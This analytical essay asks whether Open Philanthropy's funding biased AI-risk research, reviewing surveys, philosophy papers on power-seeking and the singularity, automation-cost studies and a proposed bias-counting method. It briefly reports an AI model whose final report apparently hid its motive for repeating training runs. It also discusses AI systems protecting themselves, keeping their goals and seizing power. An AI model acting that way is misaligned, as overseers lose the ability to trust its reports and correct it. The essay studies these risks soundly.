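AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times. It ran the latest survey in 2024 but still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, so the most recent full results are from October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports 2,778 respondents, 15 per cent of the researchers contacted. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the project. In the acknowledgements, Grace and colleagues also thank Berger, Levine, Carlsmith and Cotra, who all worked at Open Philanthropy, for unspecified help.

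Every respondent to the survey divided 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5 per cent. Each respondent also got one of three versions of a more direct question about the chance of AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 5 per cent for both the basic version and the one limited to 100 years, and 10 per cent for the one specifying that people would be unable to control the AI.

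Those answers are inconsistent, because extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a cause seems to have made extinction easier to imagine. Van Erven had complained that the extinction questions were vague about the cause, and the more specific one produced the higher figure.

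The wording affected timelines even more. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and Grace and colleagues don't know why they are 69 years apart. One possible reason is that people asked about occupations had to think about particular jobs first, such as surgeon and truck driver. Asking for the probability by a given year, instead of the year for a given probability, also doubled the median wait for machines to outperform people at every task, from 17 years to 34.

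A writer can therefore take either message from the same survey:

| Subject | Figure that sounds alarming | Figure that sounds reassuring |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run effects | 38 to 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction | 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones |
| Even chance of human-level AI | 2047 (all tasks) | 2116 (all occupations) |
| Change since the 2022 survey | The date for all tasks moved 13 years closer | The mean chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9% |
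| Speed of AI progress | 35% would feel most optimistic if it were slower | 39% would feel most optimistic if it were faster |
| Concern about AI | 70% wanted society to give safety research more priority | 55% thought people's concerns came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings |

Many respondents were both optimistic and worried. Of the 68 per cent who thought good outcomes more likely, nearly half gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad ones. Someone who puts the probability of a good outcome at 80 per cent and of extinction at 10 per cent, for example, belongs to both groups.

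*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) mentions the optimistic majority but uses the range of 38 to 51 per cent as part of a warning. TIME's *Katja Grace* is more neutral, saying that views vary widely, but it adds that researchers "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research", when 70 per cent did, a large majority but not all.

The third row of the table is the most useful for judging the charge of alarmism. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers came to expect powerful AI much sooner, yet their average estimate of the danger fell by about a third. AI Impacts invited authors from more conferences in 2023, but authors from the original two conferences gave similar answers to the rest. A donor that wanted findings of both short timelines and high risk would have got only the shorter timelines from this survey, and AI Impacts published both changes.

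### Who answered the survey, and who didn't

The obvious weakness is that 85 per cent of the people contacted did not take part. In the comments under Grace (2024), in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader suggested that researchers who weren't worried about AI might have been less likely to open the survey. This could matter a lot. In the question about long-run effects, 58 per cent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. If the people who didn't respond were half as likely to do so, the share among everyone contacted would be

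$$0.15 \times 58 + 0.85 \times 29 \approx 33\%$$

and the median would fall below 5 per cent.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that the bias is so large. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". About 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit on seeing the questions about extinction. Those who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent, so the result is unlikely to come from people who were already very worried about AI. However, this comparison would miss people who had thought hard about the risk, rejected it and then refused to take part, as Dietterich did.

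A selection effect may also work in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. That would make powerful AI seem closer, but not necessarily more dangerous.

AI Impacts also addresses the suspicion that it wanted to please its funders. It says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so it had little reason to do anything special to get it. This argument is weak, because money may come easily precisely when a project suits its donors. Its better argument is that much of the money went to paying respondents about $50 each to raise the response rate, and someone who wanted a biased sample would have had little reason to pay for a broader one.

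A stronger test would compare the results with surveys that had other funders. Grace and colleagues make suggestive comparisons with other surveys, but they don't sort them by donor. A 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers gave a median of 2 per cent for extremely bad outcomes and 20 per cent for extremely good ones. AI Impacts' 2023 respondents look more worried, with medians of 5 and 10 per cent. But in a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, 72 per cent were optimistic about where AI would end up and 17 per cent were pessimistic. That optimistic share is close to the 68 per cent in AI Impacts' survey.

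LEAP's experts also estimated 5 per cent, but the match is partly a coincidence, because they were estimating the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 that most people could survive.

AI researchers seem to have become more worried since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey, possibly the one Alexander cited, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The questions about speed differ from those asked in 2023, so the size of the change is uncertain.

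At least one 2023 forecast by the respondents who gave the reassuring date of 2116 has proved wrong. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, but AI had done both mathematical tasks by the autumn of 2026.

### Two papers from a fellowship on AI safety

The Center for AI Safety, one of the grantees in Politico's report, ran a fellowship for philosophers, some of whom argued against parts of the case for alarm about AI. The documented tie is between Open Philanthropy and the center, which is a weaker link than a grant for either paper.

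Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini had a second connection to Open Philanthropy because they entered their paper, *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, in its 2023 essay contest. It was not one of the six winners. The paper describes language agents, which are systems that repeatedly call a language model to make plans and act on them. These agents store their goals and beliefs as text, so people can predict their behaviour much as they predict one another's.

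The argument assumes that the chance of losing control of AGI is proportional to the difficulty of giving it the right goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then argue that language agents ease three parts of that problem:

- A designer who trains an AI with a numerical score may reward the wrong thing. A language agent can receive its goal in ordinary words.
- An AI may learn a goal that matches the right one only in training. One program trained to open chests with keys learned to value the keys themselves, and collected more than it could use. A language model already knows what keys are for.
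- People can't easily read the reasons for a decision from the numbers inside a neural network. They can read a language agent's written plans.

This argument implies a lower risk than under some other design but gives no absolute figure. Halving the difficulty would cut a 10 per cent risk to 5 per cent and a 0.2 per cent risk to 0.1 per cent, so Yudkowsky and a superforecaster could both accept the argument and still disagree almost as much as before.

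The strongest reply is that developers may stop building agents of this kind. Readers of the contest entry asked whether such agents would be too slow to compete, and how anyone would protect the underlying model from attack. Developers can also train the language model itself by rewarding it for completing tasks, which brings back the danger of rewarding the wrong thing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can answer that their claim is about one design, so the faults of another don't refute it. But their argument becomes less reassuring as the industry uses that design less.

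Epoch's test of AI research gives some evidence about written plans. A reader could have found Claude Fable 5's motive for repeating training runs in everything it wrote, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would expect, but probably not in its final report alone.

The philosopher Yum objected on different grounds, arguing that an AI that reliably follows instructions is more useful to people who want to cause harm. Kirk-Giannini replied that the paper claims only a lower risk of humans losing control. That is a fair defence, but it means the paper doesn't show that AI is safer overall.

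J. Dmitri Gallow wrote a draft on power-seeking, *Instrumental Divergence*, as part of the same fellowship. In it he tests an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that nearly any goal gives an AI reason to protect itself, keep its goals, improve itself and acquire resources, and that catastrophe is therefore the default result of building superintelligence. Gallow imagines an agent whose basic desires are chosen at random and asks which choices it would tend to make if it were rational.

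Suppose that one door leads to a single outcome, and a second door leads to a choice between two others. If an agent is equally likely to prefer any of the three, it will choose the second door two times out of three. Gallow finds this bias towards keeping options open, as well as biases towards leaving less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires. He finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concludes that the results support the prediction of catastrophe only weakly.

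Real AI systems don't have random desires, though. Companies train them for long and difficult tasks, many of which are easier with more money or computing power, so the bias towards gaining resources could be stronger than in Gallow's model. Training could also weaken that bias by teaching systems to accept limits and correction. Gallow's result therefore means we can't infer that an AI system is dangerous just because it is rational, but it doesn't show what trained systems will want.

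Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to this kind of doubt but say that how strong the arguments are is still being investigated. They add that an AI could want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity. A country can seek power without wiping out its rivals, partly because it may care at least a little about the people in them. The comparison is only partly comforting, since countries also hold back because their rivals can hurt them, and a much stronger AI would have less to fear.

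### Thorstad and the Global Priorities Institute

Of the invited reviewers of Carlsmith's report, David Thorstad gave by far the lowest estimate of the risk. His best-known paper on AI was a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute. Defenders of Open Philanthropy should count the paper as research it funded only if they can point to a grant to the institute that covered his work there, and even then the grant would be general support.

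Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* disputes the claim that AI will quickly improve itself until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Harris's *Summary* describes the supposed mechanism, a feedback loop like the one in Davidson's takeoff model. Thorstad argues that this requires a long run of rapid growth, and that neither Bostrom nor the philosopher David Chalmers gives good enough reasons to expect one.

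Self-improvement alone doesn't imply an intelligence explosion, because the gains may shrink with each round. If each round adds 10 per cent to an AI's ability, 100 rounds multiply it by nearly 14,000. But if the first round adds 10 per cent and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Thorstad thinks diminishing gains are likely because good ideas get harder to find, and because research can hit physical limits or be held up by its slowest step. His evidence includes computer chips, where each doubling in density came to require about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

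The best reply is that ideas do get harder to find, but whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly they do. Suppose that doubling an AI's ability also doubles the speed of its research. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the last, the time needed falls by a quarter each time, from 12 months to 9 and then to less than 7. If each takes three times as much work, the time grows from 12 months to 18 and then to 27.

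Recent events have made the first case harder to dismiss. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic is evidence that the feedback has begun. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, says there is "a real risk" that AI's abilities will rapidly outrun people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories know the work well, though they may overrate its importance. Neither source shows that growth will continue through several orders of magnitude, which is the step Thorstad disputes.

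Thorstad's route to the institute is relevant to the suspicion that donors in this field support only believers. In an interview for Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he said he got into the subject mostly because it was a job, which he took in 2020 with the philosopher Hilary Greaves. The Global Priorities Institute also wrote in a research agenda that it was "just as interested" in careful arguments against AI risks as in arguments for them. This is evidence about how an institute in the effective altruism movement chose its work, regardless of who funded it.

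*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a later paper connected with the institute and accepted by a philosophy journal in 2025, goes further than Gallow by arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that drops a goal can no longer fail at it, so it is hard to say when the agent acts irrationally. The natural reply is that an agent can foresee that changing its goal would leave its current goal unmet, and so has a reason to prevent the change. Gallow's second bias supports that reply. The project also involved the Future Impact Group, and a defender would need evidence of a grant before counting this paper as research funded by Open Philanthropy.

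### When automation is worth the cost

Economists have found another reason for reassurance, which is that AI may replace workers slowly even where it could do their jobs. *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), from MIT, covers computer vision, the part of AI that interprets images. It estimates how accurate a system must be to do a given task, what the system would cost, and whether an employer would save money by building it. At the prices of the time, automation would have saved money on tasks that made up only 23 per cent of the wages American businesses paid for vision tasks.

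If ten workers earn $50,000 each and spend 5 per cent of their time inspecting parts, automating the inspections would save at most $25,000 a year. A system that costs $100,000 a year wouldn't be worth building, even if it worked perfectly. But a supplier that served 20 such firms with the same system could cover its costs by charging each firm $5,000 a year. The study found that cheaper systems or services shared between firms would speed up automation.

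The study's funding statement credits the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, so it counts as an Open Philanthropy-funded finding only if an Open Philanthropy grant to the research group also contributed. It's still useful for comparison as work with a different sponsor. MIT IDE's *New Research May Calm Some of the AI Job-loss Clamor–For Now* (2024) presented the result as good news for worried workers, although the study expected job losses to be substantial as well as gradual.

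In a follow-up, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), from MIT, IBM and a Swiss university, found an even smaller share. They examined 420 vision tasks in 263 occupations and surveyed 3,778 workers and other experts, partly to learn how accurately each task must be done. They also allowed for partial automation, in which AI does the easier part of a task and a person does the rest. About 11 per cent of the pay for these tasks was worth automating for a single firm, most of it through partial automation, because the last few points of accuracy cost far more than the first. The share rises sharply if the whole economy uses the same systems, and Li and colleagues expect it to be considerably larger once language models are included.

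Falling prices may have weakened both estimates. If all its costs fell at Epoch's average rate of 13-fold a year, a $100,000 system would cost under $8,000 after one year. They probably don't all fall that fast, since a firm also has to collect its own data and change how its staff work. AI has not had a large effect on employment so far, which fits the gradual automation the MIT researchers describe, but neither study estimates when transformative AI will arrive or how dangerous it will be.

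## How representative the low-risk cases are

A defender of Open Philanthropy can name more than a dozen reports, papers and essays that have some tie to its funding and make AI look less dangerous, further off or slower to improve. This list can't show how often such results occur, because people chose the studies for their findings. The total number of studies is also unknown, and fifteen low-risk results would be a lot out of 30 but very few out of 500.

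The public record of grants is also incomplete. Open Philanthropy publishes almost all of its grants but withholds some for reasons of safety, privacy or impact, for example when publicity could help a grantee's political opponents, according to its page *Our process for publishing grant pages*. It publishes some contracts made for "grant-like" purposes, such as research on a priority topic, but no others. Since 2023 it has left most individuals' names off its grant pages. The missing contracts matter most, because under a contract the funder sets the question. The forecasts that Jacob Steinhardt commissioned may be an example, since Open Philanthropy probably paid the forecasting company directly. Open Philanthropy's grants list includes $100,000 for Steinhardt in November 2022, but that was for alignment research.

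Even a complete list of grants would not show which studies they funded. Epoch AI published 73 short analyses in 2025, mostly with general support funding. A large grant for a training course may produce no research.

### How to make a proper count

A proper count requires deciding which studies to include before looking at the results. One workable rule would include everything made public between two dates that estimates the risk from AI, forecasts when AI will reach a defined ability or measures how fast it is improving, if Open Philanthropy was paying the people who wrote it. The rule has to cover web reports and forum posts. Campos and Schiff note that the field set up its own forums for sharing research without formal peer review, and a count of only journal articles would miss Carlsmith's report and nearly everything from Epoch. In-house research, contracts, project grants and general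 support should be counted separately, since the funder had a different amount of control over each.

The next step is to draw a random sample of the studies, preferably by taking a set number from each organisation and weighting the results afterwards. A simple random draw would give the organisations with the most studies too much influence. If there were 200 studies in all, Epoch's 73 from 2025 would fill about 22 places in a sample of 60.

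Someone should then remove the names of authors and funders and give the coders only the question, date and result. Two coders would separately rate each result as low, high or neither against a fixed baseline, such as the latest broad survey of AI researchers available when the study came out. This blinding would be imperfect, because anyone who follows the field will recognise the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. Coders from outside the field would recognise fewer results, but they would need training to distinguish, for example, forecasts of extinction from forecasts of lost human control. Other people should compare the results with the funder's own estimates, because doing so would reveal the funder to the coders.

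The last step is to do the same for studies of the same questions, from the same years, that other people paid for. Campos and Schiff write that this field judges a grant to Alice for a line of research by how much further that research gets than it would have without her. Judging bias the same way means comparing what researchers reported with what they would have reported if someone else had paid. The studies with other funders are a stand-in for the latter.

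A comparison group is hard to find because Open Philanthropy dominates the field. *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online digest, puts the 2025 AI safety grants of its successor, Coefficient Giving, at about $400 million, a broader total than Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million. The other funders it lists gave about $154 million together, with some double counting. Many of them are also worried about AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $35 million in 89 grants, mostly to reduce existential risk, and its donor Jaan Tallinn favours speed limits and off-switches for AI. Comparing Open Philanthropy with that fund would show whether Open Philanthropy is more alarmist than other worried donors. Schmidt Sciences' wider AI programme is more concerned with benefits and faster progress, but its $10 million for AI safety went to basic research, which may contain few estimates of risk.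 A second comparison group should therefore come from universities and government agencies with no money from AI safety donors.

This method would still miss anything the funder or a nervous grantee kept unpublished. Asking what became of each estimate promised under a project grant would catch some of those cases.

### A worked example

If 15 of 60 randomly chosen studies report low risk, the share is 25 per cent. The margin of error at the usual 95 per cent level is

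$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{60}} \approx 0.11$$

or 11 percentage points either way, so the true share is probably between 14 and 36 per cent. On its own this says nothing about bias, because it could be higher or lower than the share among studies with other funding. The table gives three possible results from 60 comparison studies.

| Low-risk results with other funding | Low-risk share in the funder's studies | 95% range for the difference |
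|---|---|---|
| 30 of 60 (50%) | 25 points lower | 8 to 42 points lower |
| 18 of 60 (30%) | 5 points lower | 21 points lower to 11 points higher |
| 6 of 60 (10%) | 15 points higher | 2 to 28 points higher |

The 25 per cent figure is the same in all three rows, but the first row would support the alarm charge, the last would support Yudkowsky's opposite charge, and the middle row would leave both open.

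Sixty studies in each group is also rather few. If the bias were as large as the one in drug research, which would cut the share of unwelcome results from 50 to 33 per cent, the researchers would miss it slightly more than half the time. They would need about 130 studies in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

The margin of error is wider when results are related, as they are across successive waves of the LEAP panel. If the 60 results came from 20 projects with three results each, and results from the same project had a correlation of 0.5, the margin would grow from 11 points to about 15. But if only 80 studies were eligible, the margin for a sample of 60 would shrink to 6 points, and the researchers could reasonably read the other 20 too.

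### How medicine measured the effect of funding

Medical researchers have made many such comparisons. The figure of 1.34 for favourable conclusions in industry-funded research comes from Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers. The papers compared studies of drugs and medical devices that had industry sponsors with studies that had other sponsors. The review pooled the ratios for several outcomes:

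| Outcome | Frequency in industry-sponsored studies relative to others | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

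Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called this "definitive evidence" of bias, according to *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017). That is a little strong, since the review rates the quality of the evidence as moderate on whether products work and low on conclusions. But both confidence intervals are well above 1.

The review in the last row found that industry-sponsored studies were more often properly blinded, and it found no difference in how they assigned patients, followed them up or chose which outcomes to report. The sponsors' products still came out ahead more often, so the usual checks of a study's quality would not have revealed the bias. For the same reason, the careful methods of Epoch and the Forecasting Research Institute do not prove that their results are unaffected by funding.

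The reviewers list other ways a sponsor can influence a study, including through the framing of the question. The AI Impacts survey showed how much wording can matter. Counting only the answers would miss a funder's influence on the questions.

In medicine, conclusions match results less often in industry-sponsored studies than in others. The ratio is 0.83, so if they match in 90 per cent of other studies, they match in only about 75 per cent of industry-sponsored ones. A count of AI research should therefore rate the forecast in the full report and the message of the summary separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's post on LEAP's ninth wave would be a good test, because it left out the experts' overall estimate.

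The size of the effect found in drug trials can't be applied to Open Philanthropy. A drug company wants its drug to look good, so everyone agrees on which results are favourable, but Yudkowsky and the funder's other critics disagree about which answer Open Philanthropy wanted. Coders should therefore rate results only as high or low, without judging which the funder preferred. Studies of AI risk are also few and define their outcomes differently from one another, whereas drug trials are numerous and often ask nearly the same question. Finally, the Cochrane figures describe a whole industry, and a single donor could be much more or much less biased than the average.

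Politico's critics and the people who argued with Yudkowsky about Open Philanthropy's past beliefs relied on remembered conversations, individual grants and a few prominent reports. Neither group cited a comparable count for AI safety.

### Where the AI money went

Three short public grants lists can give a rough idea of how much of the money could have produced a low-risk finding. Open Philanthropy listed 25 grants of all kinds in autumn 2024 and another 25, nearly all under its AI programme, in early 2025. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* shows 20 from June 2025.

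The coding rule uses only a grant's title and recipient. A grant counts if it has the AI label or is plainly about AI, and all its money goes into one of three groups:

- **Estimation:** research on AI's risks, timelines or rate of progress, such as Epoch's general support.
- **Technical work:** safety and security research and tests of AI systems. Most of this presupposes a risk without measuring it.
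- **Policy and training:** everything else, including advocacy, courses and conferences.

| List | AI grants with a stated sum | Total | Estimation | Technical work | Policy and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | 8 | $5.3 million | 27% | 16% | 56% |
| Early 2025 | 24 | $27.9 million | 28% | 17% | 55% |
| June 2025 | 16 | $56.0 million | 0% | 31% | 69% |
| All three | 48 | $89.2 million | 10% | 26% | 64% |

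The 10 per cent figure depends on which grants count as estimation. Tests of AI systems could count, since a test of how well AI can hack is evidence about danger, and including them would raise the share to 18 per cent. The $10.08 million that the Forecasting Research Institute received in February 2025 is on none of the three lists, probably because Open Philanthropy filed it under another programme. Adding it as well would raise the share to 26 per cent.

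A single large grant can also change the share of funding that goes to estimation. In 2022, that share was about 22 per cent of some $72 million in AI grants, but it falls to 4 per cent without a $13.3 million grant to MIT for research on AI trends and impacts.

The database's labels also make AI grants hard to identify. The largest grant in the table, $25.6 million in June 2025 for BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety, is labelled "Global Catastrophic Risks". Sorting by the AI label alone would miss it and put policy and training that month at 40 per cent instead of 69. Yet a $10,000 grant for a conference on "abundance" does have the AI label. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an analysis written as part of a paid work trial at Epoch, relied on the website because it found only three grants with the AI label in the downloadable version of the database at the time.

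The three lists are not a random sample, and they probably understate technical work. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* says that the funder's technical team made over $150 million in grants in 2025, which would be at least 43 per cent of the $351 million. The balance may have shifted further towards technical work in 2026, when Coefficient Giving approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, for Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment (making AI act as people intend). Training also received a large share in earlier years. Berger writes that the early AI money went mainly to "talent pipelines and early-stage research centers".

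On these figures, between a tenth and a quarter of the money paid for work that could have found a low risk or a long timeline. Most of the rest paid for work that couldn't have produced a counterexample to the charge of alarmism, however free the grantees were, so it would be unfair to count the lack of low-risk findings there as bias in the results. But that lack is what one would expect if Raji's complaint about the choice of questions is correct, because funding alignment research presupposes that there is something to align.

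### Which cases survive

A case is good evidence about Open Philanthropy's influence on results only if people outside its staff reached the finding, Open Philanthropy paid for the work before the result was known, and the result was lower, later or slower than the funder's own estimates at the time.

| Case | Independent | Paid for beforehand | Contrary to the funder's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
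| LEAP's dates for AGI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forecasts commissioned by Steinhardt | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Epoch's tempering results | Yes | General support | Partly |
| AI Impacts' 2023 survey | Mostly | Yes, with another donor | Partly |
| Sceptics in the disagreement project | Yes | Yes | By design |
| The 2022 tournament | Yes | Not directly | Yes |
| Prize-winning essays | Yes | No | Mostly |
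| RAND's biological experiment | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
| CSET's *AI and Compute* | Yes | Possibly | Barely |
| Papers from the Center for AI Safety's fellowship | Yes | Indirectly | Unclear |
| MIT's study of automation costs | Yes | Possibly | Unclear |
| Thorstad's paper and RAND's extinction study | Yes | Not shown | Partly |
| Reports by Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith | No | Yes | Only Davidson's 2021 report |

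The superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's report is the best case. Open Philanthropy chose to pay for it, and the forecasters' overall estimate of 1 per cent came a year after Carlsmith raised his own to more than 10 per cent. LEAP also qualifies, but only for its dates. Its experts' risk estimate is harder to compare with Carlsmith's because it covers a different kind of disaster. The two cases overlap a little, since both used superforecasters, but LEAP's experts gave nearly the same dates as its superforecasters.

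Steinhardt's forecasts would be a third case if someone could document the payment. Epoch's tests of AI research and office work found clear limits in the newest models, but Coefficient Giving can accept those limits and still expect transformative AI within a few years. Similarly, the AI Impacts survey gave a lower median risk than Carlsmith's revised figure, but it also moved the expected date of powerful AI closer. Some Open Philanthropy staff had helped with the survey.

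The case for including the MIT study is slightly stronger than its funding statement suggests. Open Philanthropy gave MIT a grant in 2022, before the study appeared, and another of $3.6 million in 2025. Both were for research on AI's trends and impacts, which fits a study of automation costs. But the statement mentions neither grant, and the study isn't about risk or timelines.

The tournament is the most famous case, but it doesn't count as research funded by Open Philanthropy because other donors paid for the forecasting. One could reasonably include it anyway, since Open Philanthropy was already funding the organisers when the results came out. It would then be evidence about what a grantee felt free to publish, but not about what the forecasters felt free to say.

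These tests remove weak cases, but the remaining ones aren't a random sample, because people found all of them by looking for low estimates. It is also only fair to apply the same tests to alarming results, and several well-known ones do no better. Other donors paid for the high forecasts of the tournament's AI experts too, and the disagreement project's organisers recruited the members of its worried group because they were already worried. Open Philanthropy did help to fund the AI Impacts survey, but the survey's highest median, 10 per cent, was no higher than what the funder's staff already believed.
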